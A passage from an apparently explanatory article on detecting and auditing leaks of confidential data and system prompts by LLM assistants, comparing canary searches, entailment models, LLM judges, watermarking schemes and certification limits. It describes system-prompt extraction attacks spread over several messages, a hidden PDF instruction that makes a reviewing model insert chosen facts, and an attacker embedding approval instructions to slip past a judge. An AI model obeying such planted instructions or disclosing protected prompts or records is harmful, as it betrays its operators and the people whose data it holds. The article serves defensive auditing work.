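Hints are harder to detect. "Joan has reduced her hours for health reasons" doesn't imply kidney failure, so the company would have to add a broader statement to its list, such as "Joan Petrie has a health problem". The request for a hotel near a dialysis unit doesn't strictly imply even that, because she might be visiting a relative. A salary of "a bit over sixty-one thousand" doesn't imply exactly £61,400 either, so the list should give a range.

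Entailment models also make mistakes on cases they should handle. Frias tried one in place of the drift guard's similarity score. Its AUC was 0.831 on the first set of instructions but 0.533 on a second set from a separate authoring session. The second set had only 30 altered and 10 faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval for that AUC ran from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may be somewhat better than guessing. Frias cites earlier work showing that standard entailment datasets contain so little negation that a model can ignore it and still score well.

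Frias also tried a more elaborate repair, combining the similarity score with a measure of shared words, and predicted that the combination would pass. It failed in the same way, scoring 0.750 on the first set of instructions but only 0.533 on the second. A company that tests a detector only on examples its own staff wrote could deploy one that does little better than chance on other people's writing.

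### LLM judges

An LLM judge gets the message, instructions on what counts as a leak and sometimes the confidential record. Unlike an entailment model, it can estimate what a reader would probably conclude from a hint. If it has Petrie's record, it can connect the dialysis unit with her illness and may link three free mornings a week to a treatment schedule. A judge without the record, like the one in AgentLeak, would probably treat the free mornings as ordinary scheduling.

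In their hand-off experiments, Wang and colleagues used a judge that sorted outputs into exact leaks, paraphrases, category-level hints and clean text. When the notes carried only weak restrictions, the judge detected 97.8% of the leaks from GPT-5-mini and 94.9% of those from DeepSeek, with precision above 97%. It was less reliable on redacted notes, where even the human readers often disagreed. An owner can't measure a judge's errors on category-level hints until somebody decides which hints count as leaks.

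Small judge models can be unreliable even when given the answer. *LLM-Redactor* used one that classified 19 of the 20 original texts as identifying their subject, but all 20 after rephrasing. Rephrasing is unlikely to make anyone easier to identify, so at least one of those classifications was probably wrong. Simple redaction left the count at 19, so data loss prevention software that only masks names and numbers would do little to hide the subjects of texts like these.

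Translation affects all three kinds of detector. If the assistant writes "Ihre Nieren arbeiten nicht mehr" (her kidneys no longer work), an embedding or entailment model trained mainly on English may miss it. A large multilingual judge can probably read the sentence, but a threshold set on English messages may not suit German ones. El Yagoubi and colleagues calibrated AgentLeak's judge only on English and warn that other languages may need a new threshold. A company could translate every message into English first and then check them all against the same list of statements.

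### Ten thousand messages and a hundred leaks

Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 contain a leak. AgentLeak's full detector, which combines a canary search, format patterns and a judge, had a recall of 0.934 and a false positive rate of 4.8%. It would flag

- 0.934 × 100 ≈ 93 leaks
- 0.048 × 9,900 ≈ 475 harmless messages.

Only 93 of its 568 alarms would be real, a precision of about 16%. Its precision was 95% in AgentLeak's own test, where leaks were far more common.

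With a recall of 0.08, the canary search on its own would flag eight leaks and raise no false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the canary search creates 80 minutes of work and the full detector creates about 95 hours.

Precision changes sharply with the number of leaks.

| Leaks in 10,000 messages | Leaks caught by the full detector | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
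| 10 | 9 | 480 | 2% |
| 100 | 93 | 475 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 934 | 432 | 68% |

With 100 leaks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. At the strictest threshold El Yagoubi and colleagues tried, the judge alone would catch 79 of the 100 leaks and raise about 119 false alarms.

A second judge could recheck the alarms. If it had 90% recall, a 5% false positive rate and errors unrelated to those of the first detector, about 84 leaks and 24 false alarms would still be flagged after the recheck. Real judges tend to misread the same messages, so the gain would be smaller.

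The canary search is still worth running beside the judge. Its eight alarms are almost certainly real, so software can block those messages at once and an investigator can start with them. Without the search, they would be queued with about 560 other alarms, only 15% of which are real. The canary alarms also provide an easy check on the judge. If the judge fails to flag messages that contain a planted marker next to a copied record, something is wrong with it. Passing that check proves little about paraphrases, which are harder to recognize. An attacker may also be able to get a message past the judge by including instructions to approve it, which wouldn't affect a string search.

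### General safety classifiers and self-editing

A ready-made safety classifier may not be able to replace the judge. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested two, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on answers from 13 models to questions designed to elicit sensitive content. Their average F1 scores were 0.01 and 0.17, respectively. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. A classifier with perfect precision and an F1 of 0.17 would find only about 9% of the sensitive answers.

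These scores don't measure how well the classifiers would recognize a paraphrase of Petrie's record. The questions came from fact-checking collections, and no model had a confidential record to leak. "Sensitive" covered damaging claims about people and dangerous misinformation as well as personal attributes. One question wrongly assumed that New York City uses unsafe pesticides. The scores do show that a general safety classifier can miss nearly all of a category it wasn't built for, so it should be tested on leaks before anyone relies on it to catch them.

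Suleymanov and colleagues also had models edit their own answers. An evaluator marks the sensitive passages and an editor rewrites them, and they repeat this up to three times. The share of answers with sensitive content fell from 0.78 to 0.51, while the usefulness score fell from 6.04 to 5.45 out of 10.

Most of that improvement came from safety instructions that the system adds to the prompt for the first draft. Those instructions alone cut the share to 0.55, with usefulness at 5.55, so the editing loop contributed only 4 of the 27 percentage points on average. The loop helped GPT-5 more, reducing its share from 0.37 to 0.28 with hardly any loss of usefulness. Llama 3.3 70B's share fell to 0.19, largely because it deleted text, and its average answer shrank from 1,479 characters to 394.

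The scores come from a GPT-5 judge. People who checked it agreed with at least 97% of its privacy verdicts, but they agreed with all of its verdicts on only 77% of the unprotected answers.

Even a modest editing step could be useful when most alarms are false. If software rewrites each flagged message instead of sending it to an investigator, the 475 false alarms make those messages slightly vaguer but create no extra work for staff. But the rewriting loop needs two to four times the computing power of a single answer, and nobody learns why the assistant tried to disclose the secret.

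### Reworded system prompts

System prompts are a good test for these methods because a faithful summary of a company's instructions is nearly as useful to a competitor as the exact text. *PSM* (2025) counts a system prompt as leaked if an answer meets either of two criteria. The first is that the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in the prompt and the answer covers more than 90% of the prompt. The second is that an LLM judge decides the answer contains a paraphrase of the prompt.

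The second test catches rewording, but neither test catches a small leak. If an answer reveals one confidential sentence from a ten-sentence prompt, the matching word sequence covers only about 10% of the prompt, and the judge is instructed to return zero unless the answer fully preserves the prompt's meaning. A developer who has put an unreleased product's name in a system prompt should test each sentence of the prompt separately.

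Other detectors examine the request instead of the answer. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LeakGauge, which adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" after the user's message. Before the model writes anything, LeakGauge reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of the added sentence, and a very small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score. An attack changes the probabilities because it makes the model more likely to continue with a disclosure. Across 11 models, the AUC was at least 0.94 even for attacks and protected texts that were not in the network's training data. LeakGauge still worked when attackers asked for a translation or other rewording instead of an exact copy.

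The harmless messages in the system-prompt tests were trivia questions, which are easy to tell apart from requests for hidden instructions. A user who asks an assistant to explain its own rules would be a harder case. About half the messages were attacks, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a system that looks for attacks spread over several messages. It links each message to the most similar earlier one and passes suspicious groups to a classifier. A question about "guidelines" and a later request for their "precise wording" may each look harmless, but together they can form part of an attack. AdvGuard found 91% to 100% of attacks in mixed traffic, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. Against two automated attackers, it kept exact leaks to 1% or less and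 substring leaks to between 1% and 9%. Both measures rely on string matching, so they don't show how often a paraphrased prompt leaked.

AdvGuard never examines the model's answers, so it can detect behavior associated with extraction but can't determine whether a leak has occurred, as Nayan and colleagues acknowledge. Neither system would help with the staffing report about Petrie, because nobody attacked the assistant to get it. An employee asked for an ordinary report, and the assistant included too much information.

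A developer can also check whether another chatbot is using a stolen prompt. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) compares chatbots' answers to the same questions to tell whether one is running a clone of another's system prompt. With 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, the AUC was at least 0.889 even after a model had completely rewritten the stolen prompt. The rewritten prompt still made the chatbot behave in much the same way.

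That test assumed the thief wasn't trying to evade this method. When the cloned prompt also told the chatbot to use a formal academic tone, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on one benchmark, close to guessing, but barely changed on another. The method is similar to planting access keys and watching for their use, but matching behavior is much weaker evidence than a matching key.

### Detectors that hold the secret

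A detector that looks for the meaning of Petrie's record usually needs the record in some form, whereas a search for her marker needs only the marker, which reveals nothing about her. An embedding is designed to retain much of a text's meaning. An entailment detector keeps a list of plain statements such as "Joan Petrie has kidney failure", which is probably the most convenient format for a thief. A judge with access to the record needs it again for every message it checks. If an outside provider runs the judge, the company sends Petrie's medical details there thousands of times, and the Dragos study found that three providers had lost customers' prompts.

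A value search also needs a copy of the secret, but it can store that copy as a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate from the value and impractical to reverse. This protects a long random password but not a five-digit salary, because a thief can hash every five-digit number and see which one matches. Hashing also doesn't work for comparing meaning, since two paraphrases have completely different hashes.

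Some detectors, such as AgentLeak's judge, avoid the problem by working without the secret. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LeakGauge. One had to hold the first 20 tokens of the protected text, because it measured how readily the model would continue with them. The other used the generic sentence about giving away the system prompt. With unfamiliar attacks and prompts, holding the secret gave no advantage in detecting extraction attempts. The generic version's AUC ranged from 0.944 to 0.991 over the 11 models, compared with 0.813 to 0.962 for the version that held the secret.

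### SemTrace: a mark made of facts

An owner could plant a canary defined by its meaning instead of searching for the secret's meaning. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried this on conference papers, where an organizer may want to know whether a reviewer had a language model write the review.

SemTrace first finds 24 facts in the paper under review that reviews seldom mention, and arranges them in 12 pairs. A secret code of 12 zeros and ones selects one fact from each pair. SemTrace then adds invisible text to the PDF, instructing any model that reads it to include the 12 selected facts in its review. An entailment model checks the review, two sentences at a time, for both facts in each pair. A pair counts as a match if the model finds only the selected fact, and as a mismatch if it finds only the other one. Unclear pairs don't count. The score is the number of matches minus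 the number of mismatches, but a review with fewer than eight clear pairs gets −13.

The mark is a choice of facts, so a reviewer can change every word without removing it. The table shows the results after another model paraphrased the reviews. The "neutral" paraphraser only reworded them, while the "warned" one was also told that they might contain some kind of watermark.

| Conference | Version of the review | AUC | Share detected |
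|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | Original | 1.000 | 100% |
| ICML 2023 | Neutral paraphrase | 0.880 | 68% |
| ICML 2023 | Warned paraphrase | 0.990 | 98% |
| ICLR 2024 | Original | 0.990 | 98% |
| ICLR 2024 | Neutral paraphrase | 0.960 | 92% |
| ICLR 2024 | Warned paraphrase | 0.980 | 94% |

Paraphrasing mostly removed facts and seldom swapped one for its partner. In the ICML reviews, the average number of clear pairs fell from 10.76 to 9.06 after neutral paraphrasing, but at least 98% of the remaining facts still matched the code. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and caution that the warned paraphraser knew neither the facts nor the code, so its weaker effect doesn't show that the mark would survive an informed attacker.

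The code may have contributed little to the detection. At ICML, reviews written from unprotected copies had clear results for an average of only 1.46 pairs. Protected and unprotected reviews differed in score by an average of 23.76, which is exactly 10.76 plus the 13-point penalty. So every unprotected ICML review apparently fell below the minimum of eight pairs, and the program could have separated the two groups by counting unusual facts. A real test of the code would be to tell apart two protected copies with different codes, which a canary trap would have to do.

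SemTrace wouldn't suit Petrie's record, which contains only a handful of facts, far too few for 12 pairs. More importantly, the hidden instruction makes a model disclose details it might have left out. That is acceptable when the reader is entitled to the document and the owner only wants to trace its use, but it would defeat the purpose of protecting a medical record. The mark also depends on the model finding the hidden text and obeying it. A reviewer who types out the visible parts of the paper, or uses a model that ignores instructions in documents, gets a review without the mark.

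### SPECTRA: choosing which paraphrase to publish

SPECTRA, described by Shetty, Haque and colleagues in *Perturb Your Data* (2026), is for owners who want to find out whether someone trained a model on their documents. Before publication, a model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A separate model then measures how predictable the most surprising words are in the original and in each paraphrase. SPECTRA chooses a paraphrase that is about as predictable as the original, and the owner publishes it and keeps the original private.

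If a developer trains a model on the published version, that version's wording becomes more predictable to the model relative to the private original. For each document, the owner divides the published version's score by the original's and compares this ratio with the scoring model's. A statistical test then combines the differences across hundreds of documents.

Shetty and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens that included some of their marked documents. Each marked collection made up at most about 0.003% of that text. The table gives p-values for models trained on each collection and for the original model, which was not trained on them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had not trained on the documents.

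| Documents | Trained on them | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| Scientific papers | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The gap is more than nine orders of magnitude in every row. But with the common cutoff of 0.05, the test would have falsely flagged the untrained model in three of the four cases. With the cutoff of 0.0001 that Shetty and colleagues use, it was not flagged in any of them.

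The method needs at least 100 to 150 documents, so it can't show whether a model trained on one record. The extended version, *Perturb Your Data* (2025), also scored documents individually with the same predictability measure. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 24% of the Hacker News documents and between 4% and 9% of the others. The owner also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

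Although SPECTRA uses paraphrasing, its mark is in the wording. It tests whether the exact published sentences have become more predictable, and the models in these experiments trained on those sentences unchanged. If a developer had another model reword the documents before training, the mark would probably be much weaker, because memorization depends mainly on shared wording. The experiments didn't test the effect of such rewording.

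### SIGIL: a simulated result

An invented claim seems more likely to survive paraphrase. If a hundred of a company's documents describe "lattice-based attribution" as the gold standard in network security, a model trained on them might learn the association even if every document words it differently. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes this and four other kinds of canary, including rare words and identifiers in code comments. The owner later compares the probabilities a suspect model assigns to questions about the canaries with those it assigns to similar control questions.

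The paper reports an overall AUC of 0.892, and 0.864 when a developer has paraphrased all the text before training. Those figures come from a simulation, and Weinberg did not train any models on marked documents. In each of the 36,000 trials, a program drew 30 random scores from a bell curve, using a formula to shift the curve's center when the trial represented a trained model. For complete paraphrasing, the simulation used a survival rate of 31% for the canaries.

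An AUC from such a simulation shows how well the statistical test would work if those assumptions were right. It can't show that a trained model would retain a paraphrased canary, because the simulator assumes that some of the signal survives. Weinberg based the formula on published memorization results and names tests on real models as the main next step, but also describes the method as suitable for forensic proceedings, which is premature. The experiments in which GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 was Paris from scattered distances make the basic idea plausible, but also show that models learn such facts unreliably.

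## What does a silent alarm prove?

When an exact-match tripwire raises no alarm, the listed strings did not appear in the outputs it scanned. If Joan Petrie's employer gets no alarm for a month, her marker didn't leave through any channel the program monitored. The assistant may still have disclosed her illness in a paraphrase the program couldn't recognize, or nobody may have sent the request that would make the assistant disclose it yet.

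These two problems need different remedies. A better detector would catch the paraphrase, and more test requests might bring out a disclosure that earlier requests didn't prompt. Using only one of these remedies leaves the other problem unsolved.

### Leaks that the test never triggers

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) compared a partial test with a complete one to measure how often the partial test misses a leak. They trained versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on invented secrets, each a 16-character code attached to a project name, and trained them to refuse requests for the codes. The two models, three levels of refusal training and eight secrets per version gave 48 cases. For each case, they ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set and searched every answer for the code.

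In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt produced the code. The number of leaking prompts ranged from 1 to 722, and 13 of the 30 cases had seven or fewer.

If an auditor can test only 256 of the 4,096 prompts and picks them at random, each leaking prompt has a 15 in 16 chance of being left out. The chance of missing all of them falls as the number of leaking prompts rises.

| Leaking prompts among the 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all |
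|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 46 | 5.05% |
| 47 | 4.73% |

The chance of missing every leak averaged 41% across the 30 leaking cases, so about 12 of them would have looked clean. When only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks, the auditor needs to run 3,892 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

The last two rows of the table show what an auditor can rule out after finding no leaks. If 47 prompts had leaked, a random sample of 256 would miss them all less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can reject 47 or more leaks with 95% confidence. Up to 46 prompts could still have leaked.

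Feng and Stiller also tried two rules for choosing prompts more systematically, but both still typically missed 43% of the leaking cases. One rule found over four times as large a share of the leaking prompts as random selection did, but the extra prompts came from cases where it had already found a leak. An auditor who finds many leaks from some secrets may therefore have missed leaks from others entirely.

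In a separate test, the team used up to 256 queries to try to extract each secret. They could compare the outcome with the complete check in 30 cases. The queries failed to extract the secret in 15 of these, but the complete check found a leak in 10 of those 15. The two tests used different prompts, so 10 out of 15 isn't a general error rate, but it is a good reason to distrust a short audit that finds nothing.

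### What a complete test leaves open

Even the complete check covered only its own 4,096 prompts. In one of the 18 clean cases, a prompt outside the set extracted the code.

That case also leaked once when the team ran the same 4,096 prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time. Across all 48 cases, 2,658 combinations of case and prompt leaked in at least one of the two runs, and 342 leaked in only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every answer exactly. So a result can be repeatable on the auditor's computer and still change when a company processes requests in batches, as busy services usually do.

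A clean result for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next either. Qwen3-8B leaked none of its eight codes at the middle level of refusal training but two at the highest.

Feng and Stiller didn't test whether the models in the clean cases still knew the codes. The alarm stays silent both when a model has learned to refuse and when it never memorized the code. The original Qwen models, which had never seen the codes, also passed all 4,096 prompts. An auditor who wants to test the refusals must first confirm that the model knows the planted code, for example with a membership test.

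The team also had the models choose the most likely token at every step, whereas chatbots usually choose partly at random. If a prompt produces the secret 1% of the time, an auditor has to run it 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

### Why finding a leak is easier than ruling one out

Anyone can check a reported leak by running the prompt and searching the answer for the secret. To certify that a model never leaks, an auditor has to account for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

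One argument can sometimes cover every prompt, however many there are. If a program ignores its input and always prints "OK", nobody needs to test it 10¹⁰⁰ times. But Feng and Stiller proved that no fast method can cover every prompt for every model unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

Their proof uses a model that reads each prompt as a row of yes-or-no choices. The model has a long list of conditions, such as "choice 4 is yes, or choice 9 is no, or choice 12 is yes", and prints the secret only if the prompt satisfies all of them. To find a leak, a tester has to find a row that satisfies every condition, and certifying that the model never leaks requires proving that no such row exists.

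Finding a row is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a fast method for any of them would solve all the others. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference between solving and checking with a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

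Proving that no row exists is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a counterexample is quick to check. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but no single grid can prove that a misprinted Sudoku has none. Similarly, one leaking prompt proves that a model is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a safe model is safe.

These results depend on unproved assumptions. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a fast method of certification exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but as of late November 2026 nobody had publicly settled the question. Feng and Stiller's conclusion about short proofs requires the stronger assumption that NP and co-NP differ.

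The results concern the worst case, so they also don't show that any particular commercial model is hard to certify. Feng and Stiller found a fast method for certifying a simplified language model in which each position uses only nearby text until one final step combines everything. With two steps that combine the whole text, certification becomes co-NP-complete again. Commercial models have many such steps, so a general certificate for them seems unlikely, though a proof for a narrow use may still be possible.

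### Certified against which definition?

A certificate would also cover only the leaks that its definition includes. In Feng and Stiller's theory, a fixed program called the judge decides which outputs count as leaks. The judge can count paraphrases, translations and encodings, but only those it can decode. A leak that no efficient program can recognize falls outside the definition.

If the judge is a search for Petrie's marker, an assistant that answered every request with "her kidneys have stopped working" would pass, and the certificate would be formally correct.

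In the experiments, the judge ignored spaces and punctuation, decoded Base64 once and searched for the complete code. This check suits a 16-character code, which loses most of its value if a character is missing. But it would miss an answer that gave the first 15 characters and left the reader to guess the last.

Feng and Stiller also tested a detector that relied only on the secrets' format. After the same clean-up and decoding, it flagged any answer with 16 characters in a row from the codes' alphabet (capital letters except I and O, and the digits 2 to 9). Every answer with a complete code contains such a run, so the detector's recall is 100% by construction. On a separate collection of 26,854 stored answers, it flagged 11,400, of which 6,426 contained the right code, a precision of 56%.

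The other 4,974 flagged answers had a string of the right shape but the wrong value. They were about 24% of the answers that didn't contain the right code. If 1% of a company's outputs leaked, about 4% of this detector's alarms would be real.

Silence from such a detector is much stronger evidence than an alarm. If it flags nothing, none of the scanned answers contained a complete code in a form it could detect. It also doesn't need a copy of the secrets, so someone who steals the detector learns only their format. But the method works only for secrets with a fixed format, which an illness or a business plan doesn't have.

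### What the reader already knows

Even a detector that understood every sentence perfectly couldn't know what each reader would learn from the text. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without that access. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

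Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality, and someone knows that the American radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about Gross's height, but anyone who also has the published average can work it out, whether or not Gross's own height is in the database.

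In the same way, a colleague who has heard that Petrie earns £7,050 more than her team's average can work out Petrie's salary once the assistant gives that average.

The published fact doesn't need to concern salaries. Suppose the assistant reports that the Leeds office processed 48,215 invoices last year, and someone has told a colleague that Petrie's salary is that number plus 13,185. The colleague can calculate the salary exactly, but only with the report. Dwork's proof generalizes this example. Readers learn something from a useful release that they couldn't have predicted, and someone who knows the data can use that information as a key to encrypt a secret, which readers can't recover until they see the release. The proof also covers releases with some noise, as long as the answers stay accurate enough to be useful. It doesn't apply to a blank page or pure noise.

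Encryption avoids this problem because the intended recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A published statistic has no such key, so an honest analyst and a snooper learn the same thing from it.

The theorem shows that some dangerous outside knowledge always exists, but not that anybody has it. The remark about invoices would have to come from someone who already knew Petrie's salary. The remark about the average is much more plausible, because people often know roughly how a colleague's pay compares with everyone else's. An auditor can't reasonably claim that nobody could infer her salary from the assistant's answers, but can test what a reader with specified background knowledge could infer, and should state what that knowledge was.

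Other results concern text that someone has deliberately disguised. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a filter can't reliably judge a text's meaning if the model can transform the text in ways known only to the recipient. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are settings in which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Both are worst-case results and don't indicate how often a judge would miss an ordinary paraphrase of Petrie's record, so measured recall is better evidence of that rate.

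### Guarantees that need no alarm

Owners can still get firm guarantees if they narrow the claim or change the system.

One option is to limit what users can ask. Suppose the personnel assistant accepts only menu choices, with 12 kinds of request, 40 departments and 8 output formats. That makes 3,840 possible inputs, and the company can run them all. The result covers every request a user can make, if the live service runs the model in the same way and the records don't change. Adding a text box for comments would bring the number of possible prompts back to 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to test.

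If a trusted filter replaces every flagged answer with a fixed harmless one, no flagged answer can get out, whatever the prompt. This avoids the hard certification problem, because nobody has to predict what the model will write. However, the guarantee covers only what the filter recognizes, and blocking can itself reveal information. If the filter blocks "Petrie earns £61,400" but allows the same sentence with any other figure, the block confirms her salary.

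The owner can protect statistics with differential privacy, which Dwork proposed as an answer to her own impossibility result. It wouldn't stop anyone from working out Terry Gross's height from the Lithuanian average, but it would limit any extra risk she took by being in the database. It can't protect a letter about Petrie's sick leave, because the letter has to depend on her record.

Withholding any secret that the task doesn't require is the most dependable protection against paraphrase. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem and using measures such as access controls. An assistant that schedules meetings needs to know when Petrie is free but not why. If software removes the health entry before the model sees the file, the owner doesn't have to rely on a detector to catch leaks of it, though the software may also have to make the calendar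 less detailed. Audience allowlists can help determine which facts to remove.

Exact matching is well suited to checking that this access control works. Software normally copies records into a model's context without rewording them, so a marker in the health field should arrive intact if the field gets through. The company can search the model's input for that marker. An alarm there means the access control has failed, and it comes before the model can rephrase anything.

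Some tasks do need the secret, and for those an owner can restrict the answers instead. Glukhov and colleagues discuss limiting a model to outputs approved in advance, and note that this makes it less useful. An assistant that must answer with one of eight approved sentences can convey at most three bits of information per answer. An arbitrary five-digit salary contains more than 16 bits, so disclosing it in full would take at least six answers.

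### What a "no leak found" report must state

Feng and Stiller say their results depend on four conditions: the model, the set of prompts, the definition of a leak and the way the model ran. A company's report should cover all four, including the model version, the system prompt, the temperature setting and whether requests ran singly or in batches. It should describe how the auditor chose the prompts and how many others were possible. It should also list the channels the detector scanned, since clean final answers are weak evidence that messages between agents are clean too.

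The report also has to show that a leak was possible and that the scanner would have detected it. To show that a leak was possible, the auditor confirms that the model had access to the secrets during the test. To test the scanner, the auditor plants leaks. Someone who didn't help tune the scanner writes, say, 100 each of full copies, paraphrases, summaries and hints, all based on invented records. The auditor mixes these with harmless messages and sends them all through the same software as real traffic. This measures recall for each kind of leak and also reveals whether the scanner has crashed or is skipping a channel.

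Those recall figures determine how much the silence is worth. Suppose the auditor sends the assistant 3,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic and finds no leak. With a perfect detector, a formula that Feng and Stiller give for independent random draws puts the highest compatible leak rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. An imperfect detector sees only some of the leaks, so

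highest compatible leak rate ≈ 0.1% / recall.

The table applies this to two detectors with invented recall figures.

| Planted leaks | Marker search found | Highest compatible rate | LLM judge found | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 100 of 100 | 0.10% | 98 of 100 | 0.10% |
| Paraphrases | 0 of 100 | No useful limit | 90 of 100 | 0.11% |
| Summaries | 4 of 100 | 2.5% | 80 of 100 | 0.12% |
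| Hints | 0 of 100 | No useful limit | 30 of 100 | 0.33% |

Both detectors found nothing in the same 3,000 answers, but the marker search gives almost no evidence about paraphrases or hints. Its 2.5% limit for summaries is uncertain because finding 4 of 100 planted leaks is compatible with a true recall of about 1%, which would raise the limit to about 9%. The report should therefore give the number of planted leaks as well as the percentage found.

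Leak rates within the judge's limits could still cause real harm. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.11% would mean about 110 paraphrased leaks. The limits are also averages over ordinary requests, so they don't apply to an attacker who keeps trying unusual ones.

A judge will rarely be completely silent, because it also flags harmless messages. The report should state how many alarms it raised, who investigated them and how many they couldn't resolve. For this invented audit, the summary might read:

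> In November, we sent the assistant 3,000 requests drawn at random from October's traffic. It used its normal settings and live personnel records. We scanned its answers and tool calls but not its internal notes. The judge flagged 140 outputs, and two investigators found no leak in any of them. In a test with 100 planted leaks of each kind, the judge caught 98 full copies, 90 paraphrases, 80 summaries and 30 hints. We did not test deliberate attacks or what a colleague could infer by combining several answers.
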